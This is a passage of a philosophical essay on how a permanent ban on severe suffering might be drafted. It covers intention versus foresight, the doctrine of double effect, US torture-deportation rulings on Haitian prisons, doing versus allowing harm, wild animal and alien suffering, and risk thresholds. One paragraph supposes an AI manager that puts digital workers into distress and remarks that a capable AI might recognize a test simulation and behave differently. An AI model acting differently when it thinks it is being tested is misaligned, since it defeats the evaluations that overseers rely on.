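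A stricter exception would allow painful treatment only for the patient's own benefit and only with the best available pain relief. The exception would narrow as medicine improved, since a painful method would become illegal once a painless one was available. The ban would therefore forbid all avoidable suffering in medicine. This resembles Karl Popper's view, quoted in Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, that public policy should aim for the least "avoidable suffering". Drafters would still have to decide how much expense and medical risk a hospital must accept before pain counts as unavoidable.

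## Intended and foreseen suffering

A ban limited to intended suffering would exempt burn wards without any special exception, because the staff don't intend their patients' pain. It would also exempt squalid prisons whose officials know that inmates are in agony but don't want them to be. Whether drafters should accept both results depends on how much intentions matter and whether anyone can reliably identify them.

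### Ends, means and side effects

An end is something an agent tries to bring about for its own sake, and a means is something the agent brings about to achieve that end. Anything else the act causes is a side effect, whether or not the agent foresees it. Agents intend both their ends and their means. A sadist's end is the victim's pain. An interrogator who hurts a prisoner to make him talk intends the pain as a means, even if he does not care about it for its own sake.

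One way to tell whether suffering is a means or a side effect is to imagine the same act without the suffering and ask whether it would still achieve its purpose. An interrogator's electric shocks would achieve nothing if the prisoner had secretly taken an anesthetic, whereas changing burn patients' dressings would heal them just as well if they felt no pain. Preferring a painless alternative doesn't make the suffering a side effect. Many interrogators would happily switch to a truth drug if one worked, but they still intend the pain they cause without it.

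### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defense, sets out when someone may knowingly cause harm. The traditional version permits an act with both a good and a bad effect only if the act meets four conditions.

- **The act:** It is not wrong in itself, apart from its bad effect.
- **The end:** The agent aims at the good effect and not at the bad one.
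- **The means:** The bad effect is not the way the agent achieves the good one.
- **Proportion:** The good effect is important enough to justify causing the bad one.

The interrogator fails the test because he uses agony to get information, however many lives that information might save. The burn staff pass because cleaning a wound isn't wrong in itself, they aim to heal, the healing comes from the clean wound rather than the pain, and recovery is worth the pain they can't relieve.

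The prison is harder to judge. Its officials may aim only at public safety, and the inmates would be just as securely confined if they weren't in agony. But public safety can hardly justify agony that clean water and more space would prevent, so officials who could afford them fail the condition of proportion. If officials couldn't afford them, they would still have to ask whether they needed to lock up so many people.

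A ban on intended suffering is therefore weaker than the doctrine of double effect. It keeps the doctrine's conditions about ends and means but drops the condition that the good be proportionate to the harm, so it permits the prison even if the officials have a poor excuse. Drafters could require foreseen suffering to be justified, but judges would then have to weigh benefits against pain. Later rulers could abuse that requirement in the same way as the "good reason" exception in German animal law.

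### The closeness problem

An interrogator who gives a prisoner electric shocks could claim that he intended only to make the prisoner talk, and that the agony was a side effect. Philosophers call this the closeness problem: an agent can describe an aim so narrowly that a harm very close to it counts as a side effect. In Jonathan Bennett's example, a pilot who bombs civilians to demoralize the enemy says he needs them only to seem dead until the war is over.

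Judges on the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, disagreed about a similar case in *Pierre v. Attorney General of United States* (2008), a deportation ruling. The majority held that torture requires the goal or purpose of inflicting severe pain. Judge Rendell agreed with the outcome but objected that this definition would excuse an official who gives a detainee electric shocks purely to get information. The majority answered that people often have two purposes at once, and that causing pain is one of this official's purposes because he believes it will make the detainee talk.

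A ban on intended suffering would cover electric shocks, which make people talk by hurting them, but it might permit sleep deprivation. An interrogator who keeps a prisoner awake for days may want him too confused to keep his story straight. The confusion would be just as useful if the prisoner felt fine, so his misery is arguably a side effect.

The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed a different test that would close this gap. Roughly, he asked whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something that serves the agent's purpose and harms the victim. The interrogator does that whether he wants to cause pain or confusion. But Quinn's test would make the ban considerably wider. It seems to cover the prison, because the prison achieves its purpose by confining people and the confinement exposes them to agony. It would also cover painful experiments on animals. The burn ward would need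 an exception based on the patient's consent or benefit, which an intention test was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Whether aims affect what is permitted

Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who is ordered to bomb a town that contains a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and who asks whether he may do it. Thomson thought it would be very odd to reply that it depends on whether he would be aiming at the factory or the children. In her view, he needs to know what the bombs would do and what they would achieve. She concluded that intentions reflect an agent's character but don't determine what the agent may do. T. M. Scanlon similarly thinks that whether an act is permissible generally depends on the considerations for and against it, regardless of which ones move the agent.

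Suppose one nurse on the burn ward is a sadist. She changes dressings exactly as the doctors order, but only because she enjoys the patients' pain. A ban on intended suffering would forbid her to change them, though it would permit her colleagues to. Yet if she is the only nurse on duty, she plainly ought to change the dressings. Thomson and Scanlon seem to be right about this case, and drafters would need to word the ban so that it didn't stop her.

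Aims still matter because they affect what people do next. Thomas Nagel pointed out that someone who aims at a harm has to adjust what he does to bring it about. If the prisoner isn't in enough pain to talk, the interrogator turns up the current. The prison officials have no such reason to make the cells worse, and might improve them if they had the money. Even the sadistic nurse is likely to be rougher when nobody is watching. Scanlon accepts that intentions can matter as a guide to what an agent will do. This is enough reason for a permanent ban to treat deliberate cruelty more strictly, even if intention never makes an act wrong by itself.

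An inmate in agony gets little comfort from knowing that nobody wanted her to be there. If the ban exists because of how agony feels, it is hard to see why her protection should depend on someone else's state of mind. Deliberate cruelty can make an ordeal worse by adding humiliation, or the fear that the torturer won't stop until he gets what he wants, but a test of severity would already include that extra suffering.

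A defender of the intention test can reply that a rule has to be possible to follow. People can always avoid aiming at agony, but an official in a very poor country may expect agony whether he jails violent men in terrible conditions or lets them go. This is a good reason not to forbid all foreseen agony, but it is not a reason to ignore agony that officials could easily have avoided.

### The Haitian prison cases

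In 2000, Haiti began detaining people indefinitely if they had been deported from the United States with criminal records, even though they had already served their sentences. Many people facing deportation to Haiti sought protection under Article 3 of the United Nations Convention against Torture. But the US Senate had approved the treaty on the understanding that torture must be "specifically intended" to inflict severe pain or suffering. US rules also required them to show that torture was more likely than not.

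The leading decision is the Board of Immigration Appeals' *In re J-E-* (2002). The Board, which hears appeals from immigration judges, rejected a deportee's claim by thirteen votes to six. Haitian prisoners lacked food, water and medical care, and malnutrition had caused five of the ten prison deaths in one month. The Board blamed poverty and bad management. Even when the authorities bought enough food, officials from each prison had to travel to the warehouse by bus or taxi and carry away what they could. The government also let the Red Cross and human rights groups into the prisons, which suggests it was not running them as places of torture.

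But the Board also cited a letter in which the State Department said Haiti detained deportees "as a warning and deterrent". If the prisons deter people because they are terrible, the suffering is a means of deterrence, so the officials intend it. The Board nevertheless found no evidence that the policy aimed to intimidate anyone, and it classed the detention as a lawful sanction.

Three years later, a man named Auguste challenged this approach before the Third Circuit in *Auguste v. Ridge* (2005). According to his evidence, prisoners slept sitting or standing because the cells were so crowded. Temperatures reached 105 °F (41 °C), and inmates left their cells for about five minutes every two or three days. The judges called the conditions "miserable and inhuman" but ruled that they were not torture, because pain that is merely a foreseeable consequence of an act is not specifically intended.

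The judges explained the distinction with a Supreme Court example. A man robs a bank at gunpoint and then waits for the police, because he wants to return to prison for alcoholism treatment. He knowingly takes the money but doesn't intend the bank to lose it for good. Auguste had submitted a statement that Haiti's policy was meant to intimidate and punish deportees and teach them a lesson about its prisons. The judges said this statement wouldn't change the result. That conclusion is hard to defend even under an intention test.

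In *Lavira v. Attorney General* (2007), a panel of the same court briefly took a wider view. Lavira was an amputee with HIV and a history of supporting Haiti's exiled president. The panel accepted his claim on evidence that severe pain was the only plausible result of jailing him. It also suggested that wilful blindness (deliberately avoiding knowledge of something one suspects) might count as intent. Later that year, the Second Circuit criticized that suggestion in *Pierre v. Gonzales* (2007) and held that bad prison conditions are torture only if officials impose them intentionally rather than through "poverty, neglect, or incompetence".

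The Third Circuit then reconsidered the question in the case of Paul Pierre, who had damaged his throat by drinking battery acid and could take only liquid food through a tube. He expected to die within two or three weeks in a Haitian prison, and the US government didn't dispute that the prison would be unable to provide his diet and medical care. The majority ruled against him and overruled *Lavira*. They held that knowing for certain that a prisoner will suffer severe pain is different from intending it, and that wilful blindness can prove only knowledge.

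More recent decisions mostly follow this approach. In *Jose Gutierrez Penaloza v. Merrick Garland*, a federal appeals court accepted that lobotomies and prolonged restraint of mentally ill people in Mexico resulted from neglect. In *Matter of S-S-* (2025), the Board of Immigration Appeals reversed an immigration judge's ruling that had protected a man with schizophrenia from deportation to Haiti. It reasoned partly that Haitian guards' poor understanding of mental illness indicated that they wouldn't intend to torture him. The Board applied *J-E-* again in *Matter of D-J-L-* (2026), which concerned another mentally ill deportee. *BIA Limits Protection Under the Convention Against Torture*, an article from the immigration advocacy group CLINIC, describes *S-S-* and two related decisions as politically driven. Whether or not that is fair, an intention test gives a government that wants to deport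 people wide discretion to find that nobody intended harm.

Holper, in *Specific Intent and the Purposeful Narrowing of Victim Protection*, argues that this line of cases moves attention from the victim to the alleged torturer. She proposes that it should be enough to know that severe suffering is foreseeable. Her argument is persuasive for deportation, where the jailers aren't on trial and the court is only deciding whether to send someone to them. A criminal court has more reason to require purpose before convicting someone of torture. A permanent ban would probably have to cover both protection and punishment, and its drafters could use a stricter mental test for punishment.

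### Intent as a prohibited purpose

In 2002, the US Justice Department advised the White House that an interrogator who knew he was causing severe pain still lacked the intent to torture unless the pain was his "precise objective". The department replaced this advice in 2004. Hathaway, Nowlan and Spiegel argue in *Tortured Reasoning* that the 2002 advice applied the special intent requirement to the pain instead of the purpose. On their reading of the UN Convention against Torture, a torturer must knowingly inflict severe pain for a prohibited purpose, such as obtaining a confession, but the pain need not be his objective. The First Circuit also treated intent and purpose as separate requirements in *Fleurimond v. Bondi* (2025), although it still required the torturer to want the immediate act to hurt.

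Hathaway and colleagues find that international bodies usually infer intent from what happened. The Committee Against Torture, which monitors the convention, rarely discusses intent separately. The criminal tribunal for Rwanda said that intent is difficult or even impossible to determine without a confession, so it inferred intent from the facts. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned that officials who had hung a man naked by his arms could only have done so deliberately.

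This approach covers the interrogator who says he only wanted information, because that purpose makes his act torture. It protects the inmates much less. If Haiti jailed people only to keep the public safe, its officials had no prohibited purpose, however much they knew. Hathaway and colleagues agree with the US courts' rejection of wilful blindness. They think US immigration courts differ from international ones mainly in demanding stronger proof of intent, perhaps because immigration courts have to predict torture rather than judge past torture.

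European law can protect such inmates even if they can't prove that their treatment would be torture. As the Board of Immigration Appeals noted, the European Convention on Human Rights also stops states from expelling people who would face inhuman or degrading treatment.

Hathaway and colleagues locate the special intent in the list of prohibited purposes. If the drafters of a permanent ban dropped that list, they would have to say exactly what an offender must want or know.

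### Purpose, knowledge, wilful blindness and recklessness

The phrase "specific intent" wouldn't make clear whether a ban covers foreseen suffering. Holper shows that US criminal courts have used it to mean purpose, knowledge and sometimes wilful blindness. The table applies four clearer standards to the earlier cases, except the forest fire, which raises the separate question of suffering that people fail to prevent.

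| What the agent must do | Interrogator | Prison | Burn ward | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose:** aim at the suffering as an end or means | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| **Knowledge:** be practically certain of causing it | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered if creating a life counts as causing its pain |
| **Knowledge or wilful blindness:** know, or suspect and avoid finding out | Covered | Covered, even if officials refuse to read inspection reports | Covered | Same as for knowledge |
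| **Recklessness:** consciously take an unjustified risk of causing it | Covered | Covered if officials could reasonably do better | Not covered if staff relieve the pain as well as they can | Depends on whether the good lives justify the pain |

Adding wilful blindness makes little difference to these cases, but it could matter a great deal for digital minds. An owner who suspects that his systems can suffer might forbid anyone to test them. He would then not know that he was causing agony, so a ban that required knowledge would give him a reason to stay ignorant.

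Of these standards, only recklessness can cover the prison and exempt the burn ward, because it requires the risk to be unjustified. Many legal codes treat knowledge as automatic proof of recklessness, so drafters would need to say that "unjustified" applies to harm that is certain to occur as well as to risks. They would also have to decide how large a risk must be to count as reckless.

Future judges could abuse a test of justification, so drafters might ban deliberately causing agony in all cases and require justification only for agony that people foresee but don't intend. A corrupt judge could still excuse a terrible prison by calling the agony it causes justified, but to excuse an interrogator he would have to pretend that the interrogator wasn't trying to hurt anyone.

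### Firms, states and AI systems

An organization has no single mind, and the people in it may have different aims. In *Fleurimond*, the First Circuit sent a deportee's claim back to the Board because the Board had considered only the intentions of Haiti's senior officials. Those officials might run dreadful prisons without wanting prisoners to suffer, while guards who beat prisoners do want them to suffer. A ban limited to official policy would miss the guards, but applying it only to the guards might leave in place the officials who keep employing them.

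Knowledge can also be scattered across an organization. One official may know that the food budget has run out and another how many prisoners there are, without either realizing that the prisoners will starve. Similarly, a company manager who chooses an electrical stunning setting to protect chicken carcasses may never learn how many birds are still conscious when they are scalded. He doesn't intend their pain, and his employer can make sure he doesn't know about it. Drafters could remove ignorance as an excuse by counting everything an organization's members know as the organization's knowledge, or by requiring it to investigate likely suffering.

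It is also unclear what counts as an intention in an AI system. Suppose a company uses an AI manager to run a workforce of digital minds, and the manager keeps putting slow workers into a distressing state. Developers could copy the manager and test it in a simulation where the same treatment causes no distress. If the treatment no longer speeds up the work and the manager abandons it, the distress was probably a means. If the manager continues because the treatment also saves electricity, the distress was more likely a side effect. Nobody can run this test on a human interrogator. However, a capable AI system might recognize the simulation and behave differently.

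The manager might also have learned by trial and error, repeating whatever raised output without representing distress. Its developers wanted only faster work. The method would then work because it causes suffering, but neither the system nor anyone at the company would intend that suffering, so a ban on only intended suffering wouldn't apply.

Drafters could deal with this by banning any practice that works by making its victims suffer, whatever anyone intended. This test would cover the AI manager and a prison that deters crime through its inmates' misery. Investigators would need evidence about causes, which is often easier to get than evidence about motives. But the test wouldn't cover suffering that serves no function, such as that of a chicken scalded alive because the stunning failed. To cover such cases, the ban would still need to include suffering that people foresee, or would have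 foreseen if they had looked.

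## Failing to prevent suffering: wild animals and alien life

A ban on intended and foreseen suffering would not apply to a forest fire started by lightning, because nobody's act causes the animals' pain. If the ban also covered failing to prevent suffering, it would apply to the fire, but also to most of what happens in nature, since nearly all animals are wild and much of their suffering has no human cause.

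### Doing harm and allowing it

Most people think it is harder to justify doing harm than allowing it. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagines a runaway trolley heading for five people and a bystander who could turn it onto another track, where it would kill five others. Clearly the bystander must not turn it, but if doing and allowing harm were equally hard to justify, it wouldn't matter whether she did.

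The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* also describes a well-known case on the other side. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, finds his cousin already unconscious under the water, and lets him die. James Rachels thinks Jones behaves as badly as Smith and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Warren Quinn replies that the distinction between killing and letting die concerns how much justification each needs. The police need less justification than other people to enter a home without permission, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by a burglar.

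Quinn's main defense of the distinction between doing and allowing harm is that if others were allowed to injure a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objects that this doesn't show why rights against harm should take priority over rights to help. Fiona Woollard tries to fill this gap by arguing that a person's body and belongings are really hers only if others may not damage them and don't gain a claim to use them just by needing them. The second protection requires that she be permitted to allow some harm. A ban that covered omissions would remove that permission for as long as anyone was suffering.

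In *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why victims should care whether they are killed or allowed to die. In his example, Maria will die unless she reaches a hospital soon. In one case, Wilfred is lying injured beside the road and will die if she doesn't stop. In another, he is healthy but stuck on a narrow bridge, and she can get past only by running him over. Most people think she may drive past the injured man but must give up her own life rather than run him over on the bridge. Yet Wilfred loses his life either way, and Carlsmith sees no reason for him to prefer one death to the other. Wilfred might care whether Maria wrongs him, but killing him wrongs him more than letting him die only if the distinction between the two already matters.

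This is a strong objection to treating the distinction as a basic moral fact. An animal in a fire has no reason to care whether lightning or an arsonist started it. But Carlsmith accepts that the distinction may be justified on practical grounds, such as dividing up responsibility and making rules easier to enforce. Drafters of a permanent ban could rely on those grounds alone.

They would still need to decide what counts as an omission when someone withdraws protection. Someone who removes the safety net beneath a falling enemy seems to kill him, while someone who cancels a donation that his accountant was about to make by mistake seems only to let the recipients die. Jeff McMahan proposes that withdrawing protection counts as allowing harm only if the agent provided the protection and it either needs continuing effort or has not yet begun to work. On this test, a park service that ended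 its yearly fox vaccinations would merely allow the next outbreak. A developer who tore down someone else's wildlife fence would be doing harm to the animals that then wandered onto the road.

### Duties that compete with each other

Duties not to cause harm rarely conflict, since an agent can usually keep them all by doing nothing. They do conflict in some cases, such as when the driver of a runaway trolley will kill somebody whichever way he steers. Duties to prevent suffering conflict constantly, because time spent helping one victim can't be spent helping another. Like any goal of reducing suffering, they are also never finished.

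If nobody can fully obey a ban, whoever enforces it must decide which violations to punish. That would be dangerous under a permanent regime, because a ruler could prosecute any opponent for failing to prevent some suffering.

A ban on both causing and allowing suffering could leave someone with no legal option. A nurse who changes a burn patient's dressing causes pain, but if she leaves it alone, she allows an infection that may hurt more. Drafters could tell her to choose the option that involves less suffering, but a rule to minimize suffering could require torture whenever it would prevent greater suffering. They could instead require people to prevent suffering only by means that the rest of the ban permits. Torture would then stay illegal, but the nurse would still need a medical exception, and people would still have to choose which rescues to spend time and money on.

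Machines may have less justification than people for allowing harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm points out that reasons based on an agent's own point of view might not apply to machines without experiences. Woollard's second protection seems to be such a reason, because it lets people lead their own lives. Drafters might therefore require more rescue from such an AI system than from a person, although the system would still use energy and materials that people want for other purposes.

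### The number of wild animals

*Global abundance estimates for 9,700 bird species* gives a median estimate of about 50 billion birds, but a mean of 428 billion because the uncertainty is heavily skewed upward. Live Science puts the number of fish at 3.5 trillion. Tomasik suggests between 10 trillion and 1,000 trillion or more in *How many wild animals are there?* on Reducing Suffering, and describes his figures as amateur estimates.

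Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) estimate in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* that the soil contains about 10¹⁹ arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. That is about 200 million for every bird, using the median estimate of the number of birds. About 95 percent of these soil arthropods are mites and springtails, which are tiny relatives of insects. Tomasik estimates that there are even more nematodes, a group of mostly microscopic worms, with 10²⁰ to 10²² of them.

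### Whether suffering predominates in nature

The usual argument that wild animals suffer more than they enjoy themselves starts from how many die young. Animal Ethics (2023) explains that in a stable population, only one offspring per parent survives to adulthood on average. A female dust mite lays 60 to 100 eggs, so all but about two of her young must die before they reproduce. *Wild animal suffering and human responsibility* describes the typical wild animal as receiving no parental care and dying of predation or starvation within hours or days of birth. If these deaths are painful, such short lives leave little time for pleasure to outweigh the pain.

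The argument assumes that the young can already feel and that their deaths hurt. Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, doubt that deaths in the wild are as bad as they look. Most predators kill quickly so that their prey can't escape, and shock may dull the pain. The explorer David Livingstone described feeling "dreamy" when a lion caught him. Rats that have encountered a cat become less sensitive to pain, and a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids reverses the effect. Browning and Veit add that even a slow death by predation usually takes minutes, a very small part of most animals' lives. They also say that writers on wild suffering neglect pleasures such as eating. This reply is much weaker for an animal that lives only a day.

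In 1995, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng gave a mathematical argument for expecting more suffering than enjoyment among animals. His model assumes that feelings exist because they motivate animals, and that producing them uses resources. Under these assumptions, natural selection makes the gap between how good success feels and how bad failure feels as large as those resources allow. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found an error in his proof. In the corrected model, either suffering or enjoyment can predominate.

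A simple version shows why. Suppose nine animals fail for every one that succeeds, and using *C* units of resources on a feeling gives it an intensity of ln(*C* + 1), so each extra unit adds less than the one before. An average of *M* units is available per animal. The successful animal's enjoyment uses *C*ₑ units and each failing animal's suffering uses *C*ₛ, so *C*ₑ + 9*C*ₛ = 10*M*. The gap between enjoyment and suffering is largest when *C*ₑ + 1 is nine times *C*ₛ + 1. The table gives the results for two values of *M*.

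| Budget per animal (*M*) | Suffering of each failing animal | Suffering of all nine | Enjoyment of the successful animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.95 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 0.511 | 4.60 | 2.71 |

Enjoyment predominates with the smaller budget and suffering with the larger one. Because failure is so common, making it feel worse takes a lot of resources, so evolution makes each failure feel milder. Groff and Ng likewise suggest that the balance may lean further toward suffering in animals with more intense experiences.

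The corrected model is also weak evidence. Groff calls this kind of argument very speculative. *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* (Gloor, 2026) criticizes the idea that evolution softens suffering that animals can rarely avoid. The idea may hold for adult mayflies, which live for a day or two and have little use for pain that protects their limbs. But a baby sea turtle that survives may need its limbs for fifty years or more, so evolution would tend to favor full sensitivity to pain from the start, even though most baby turtles die. Frequent hunger can't fade either, because an animal that got used to it would stop looking for food. Internal parasites and arthritis can cause long periods of pain that serve no purpose, and evolution does little to remove pain that begins after an animal has reproduced.

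A ban on allowing suffering would apply whichever side of this dispute is right. It takes no account of pleasure, so it would cover even a forest whose animals were mostly happy. But the balance of pleasure and suffering does affect how much damage obeying the ban might do. The surest way to prevent all wild suffering is to have no wild animals, which would be a terrible loss if most of their lives are good. Gloor thinks that even people convinced that suffering predominates have strong reasons not to advocate destroying rainforests, including that the destruction would be irreversible and its side effects are uncertain. An absolute ban would not let people weigh irreversible losses against suffering.

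### If only extreme suffering counts

Limiting the ban to extreme suffering would exclude ordinary hunger, minor injuries and everyday wariness, which may make up most of the unpleasant time in wild lives. The remaining duty would still be enormous. If only one in a thousand of 50 billion birds endured a minute of agony each year, that would add up to 50 million minutes, or about 95 years, nearly as much agony as the settlement described earlier contains in total.

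The duty would shrink much more if small invertebrates can't feel extreme pain. Leaving out arthropods and nematodes would remove more than 99.9 percent of the animals in these estimates. A simple nervous system can probably distinguish fewer levels of pain than a complex one, but that doesn't tell us how bad the worst level is. A mite with only two levels might alternate between no pain and slight discomfort, or between no pain and agony. Intense pain may need more nerve cells and energy than a mite can spare, and a weak signal could be enough to make it flee, but nobody has shown that intense pain requires a large brain.

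Behavior doesn't settle the question either. Gloor mentions reports of praying mantises that went on feeding or mating despite severe injuries, which is hard to reconcile with pain that takes up all of an animal's attention. But the reports are mostly anecdotal, and the mantises may have been suppressing pain they would otherwise have felt. Conversely, an insect that stops everything else to escape heat is prioritizing escape, but it may still feel nothing as bad as what a person feels in a fire.

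### Objections to intervening in nature

The most practical objection is that nobody knows what large interventions would do. Delon and Purves (2018) argue in *Wild animal suffering is intractable* that we have no reason to predict that intervening in ecosystems would reduce suffering rather than make it worse. For example, feeding starving deer through the winter leaves more deer to compete for the same food the following year.

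*Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026) replies with a precautionary test, which Faunalytics' *Should Humans Prevent Wild Animal Suffering?* summarizes. The test subtracts a penalty for disturbing the ecosystem from the expected benefit to animals, because major disturbances tend to favor species that breed fast and die young. It also gives extra weight to irreversible damage. Vaccinating animals against painful diseases could pass, and rabies vaccination has immunized some wild populations with fairly mild ecological effects. Knowing too little to redesign whole ecosystems now is therefore a poor reason to leave every sick animal alone. But it is a reason not to write any particular method of helping into a permanent rule, since ecologists may later discover that the method does harm.

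Other people object that intervention would destroy wildness. *The Hunt for Kinder Practices* reports interviews about wild boar in Wallonia, Belgium. Several participants associated wildness with an animal's autonomy and freedom to develop spontaneously, though interviewees also acknowledged that many natural deaths are painful. A wolf that chooses where to hunt has some autonomy to lose, and constant management might make its life worse. It is harder to see what freedom a newly hatched fish would lose if it were saved from starving, and treating a deer for parasites might make it freer.

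In *Zoopolis*, Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that wild animals form sovereign communities with a right to their own territory and way of life. On this view, people shouldn't manage a forest for its animals' benefit any more than one country should run another. Sovereignty is a good reason not to seize habitats or run animals' lives, but it is a less convincing reason to withhold help, because human sovereignty depends partly on a society's ability to protect its members. If nearly all of a country's children died within days of birth, its neighbors wouldn't usually treat its borders as a reason to keep medicine out. A deer herd also has no institutions that could refuse help or consent to it.

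### Suffering on other planets

A ban on allowing suffering would have no geographical limit unless its drafters added one. It would require people to relieve suffering on other planets if they could. It would probably also need to include a duty to search, because otherwise a civilization could avoid the work by never looking. But a search could go on almost forever, since finding nothing around one star would leave billions of others to check. Waiting would also reduce the number of places people could help, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach.

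Helping alien animals would be much harder than helping animals on Earth. The usual evidence of animal pain, such as the effect of painkillers, might be no use in studying life with a separate origin. Information would also be badly out of date. Observers see a planet a thousand light-years away as it was a thousand years ago, and a probe would need more than another thousand years to get there, so it would arrive over two thousand years after the events that prompted the mission.

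Alien civilizations have a much better claim to sovereignty than deer, because they could have institutions and tell visitors to leave. They might also understand their own suffering far better than outsiders could. Yet a duty to prevent all suffering would make any society that tolerated pain a target for intervention, and a war against it could cause more agony than it ended. Offering medicine or knowledge would respect the aliens' independence, but it might not help victims whose rulers were torturing them. Drafters who wanted to protect those victims could permit intervention against torture without requiring it, so that people could consider the risk of war in each case.

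### Spreading life

Terraforming a planet means changing it so that species from Earth can live there. Like sending microbes to a lifeless world, it is an act, so a ban could cover it without covering omissions. Anyone who stocked a planet with deer and wolves could be practically certain that some of the deer would die in agony. If creating a population counts as causing the pain of its later members, a ban on foreseen suffering would forbid the project, even if it covered only extreme suffering.

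Seeding a planet with microbes is harder to classify, because animals might take billions of years to evolve or might never appear. Whether the ban covered it would depend on how likely suffering had to be for the ban to apply.

Some terraforming might even break a ban on intended suffering. Prey animals breed less and change where they feed when predators are present. Suppose planners release wolves because frightened deer will stay away from young trees. If the plan would fail without the deer's fear, the fear is a means and the planners intend it. Browning and Veit caution that prey may avoid danger without feeling constant fear, so the plan might need no suffering. If the planners want the wolves only to kill surplus deer, the pain is a side effect, because painless deaths would control the population just as well.

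A ban on spreading animal life might require people to give up relatively little. Gloor argues that even people who think happiness outweighs suffering in nature could find better uses for the future than more Darwinian ecosystems. Settlers could still grow plants for food and oxygen. People who value wild nature for its own sake would lose more, but they could still protect the ecosystems that already exist.

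The same reasoning would affect conservation on Earth, since releasing wolves in a national park is also an act with foreseeable victims. Drafters could allow such releases by exempting the restoration of species that people had removed. The exemption wouldn't cover new planets, and it would allow new suffering only in places where similar animals had lived before.

### Narrower duties to help

One compromise is a duty to rescue when the burden is reasonable. People near the forest fire would have to put it out if they could do so safely, but nobody would have to spend a lifetime looking for other fires. Many easy rescues can add up to an unreasonable burden, so the rule would need to limit how much each person must give overall. "Reasonable" would also be as open to abuse as the "good reason" exception in German animal law, and the duty would grow as technology made rescue easier.

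A duty owed only to beings that an agent controls would have a clearer limit. It would require farmers to treat sick animals, prisons to feed inmates, and owners of digital minds to relieve those minds' distress. An agent could nearly always meet these duties by taking charge of only as many beings as it could look after, so the duties would rarely conflict. The United Nations convention against torture places a similar limit on the duty to prevent torture.

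A case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports a slightly broader duty. A woman puts poison in a teapot in the morning, and by the afternoon she can either warn the person about to drink from it or save five strangers from drowning. Intuitively, she must give the warning. If people have a special duty to stop harms they set in motion, terraformers would remain responsible for the animals they released, even after losing control of them. A duty based on control alone would let an owner escape it by abandoning his animals or digital minds, so the duty should continue until someone else accepts responsibility for them. Drafters would also have to define control as creating or confining a being, because if the power to help counted as control, a sufficiently advanced civilization would control every animal within its reach.

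That duty would leave out most wild animals, but a society could still make preventing their suffering a goal, separate from the ban and open to revision. Woollard makes a similar distinction in 3:16 AM's *On doing and allowing harm*. She has a moral reason to run a marathon for a life-saving charity, but nobody can demand that she justify not running it. People pursuing the goal could begin with severe diseases such as mange, test riskier methods on islands or in fenced reserves, and drop any method that failed. Wild Animal Initiative's *Core Concepts* suggests that contraception could reduce deaths among the young in some populations without changing the total number of animals.

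The main drawback is that a later society could abandon the goal and leave wild animals without help. That risk seems more acceptable than the risk that it would repeal a ban on torture, because rulers can use torture to stay in power but gain no similar advantage from leaving deer with parasites. The permanent ban would also have to allow work toward the goal. Vaccinating a deer with a dart hurts it, so a ban on all foreseen suffering would need an exception for wildlife medicine, much like the one for burn wards.

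## How probable the suffering must be

A vet who darts a wild deer to vaccinate it runs a small risk that the dart will hit the wrong spot and leave the deer in agony. Most acts carry some risk of this kind, so any ban that also covers harm that is not certain needs a rule about how probable the suffering must be.

### Zero tolerance, certainty and a fixed ceiling

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three rules that an absolute prohibition might use. Under zero tolerance, an act breaks the ban if it has any chance of causing the forbidden result. Under a certainty rule, an act breaks the ban only if it is certain to cause that result. Under a ceiling, an act breaks the ban if the chance is above some fixed limit.

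A ban would be unworkable if it covered every act that might cause suffering, or only acts certain to cause it. The defender of a lexical threshold who proposed that compensation grows without limit accepts that any nonzero chance of agony counts, but nobody could obey a law worded that way. A law that required certainty would not stop even an interrogator who tortures with electric shocks, because he can't completely rule out that a fuse has blown when he switches on the current.

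A limit on the risk of each act does not limit the total risk from many acts. Suppose a ban permits any act whose chance of causing agony is at most one in a million. A billion acts at that limit would cause about a thousand cases of agony on average. If the risks are independent, about 700,000 acts are enough to make at least one case more likely than not. A civilization that lasted for millions of years would perform far more than a billion risky acts, so its members could all obey the ban and still be practically certain to cause agony.

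Ordinary laws also allow some foreseeable harm. A speed limit permits driving that will kill some people, and legislators accept those deaths because roads are useful. Supporters of an absolute ban can't easily make this argument, because they hold that no benefit justifies knowingly causing agony.

Huemer thinks this problem affects every view that gives one consideration absolute priority over another. His solution is to give each consideration a finite weight. If agony that is certain to occur counts against an act with weight *W*, then a probability *p* of agony counts with weight *p* × *W*. A billion risks of one in a million then weigh the same as a thousand certain cases, whether one assesses the acts separately or together. The drawback is that a large enough benefit could justify torture that is certain to occur.

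### The two skiers

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) describes a case in which a ceiling can give conflicting answers. Two skiers on different slopes are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. You believe it is permissible to kill someone who is deliberately attacking others, but never an innocent person. You don't know whether the skiers realize what they are doing.

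Suppose a rule lets you shoot as long as the chance of killing an innocent person is no more than 10 percent, and two skiers each have an independent 9 percent chance of being innocent. You may shoot either one, but if you shoot both, the chance that at least one was innocent is about 17 percent. The rule therefore seems to permit each shot but forbid shooting both.

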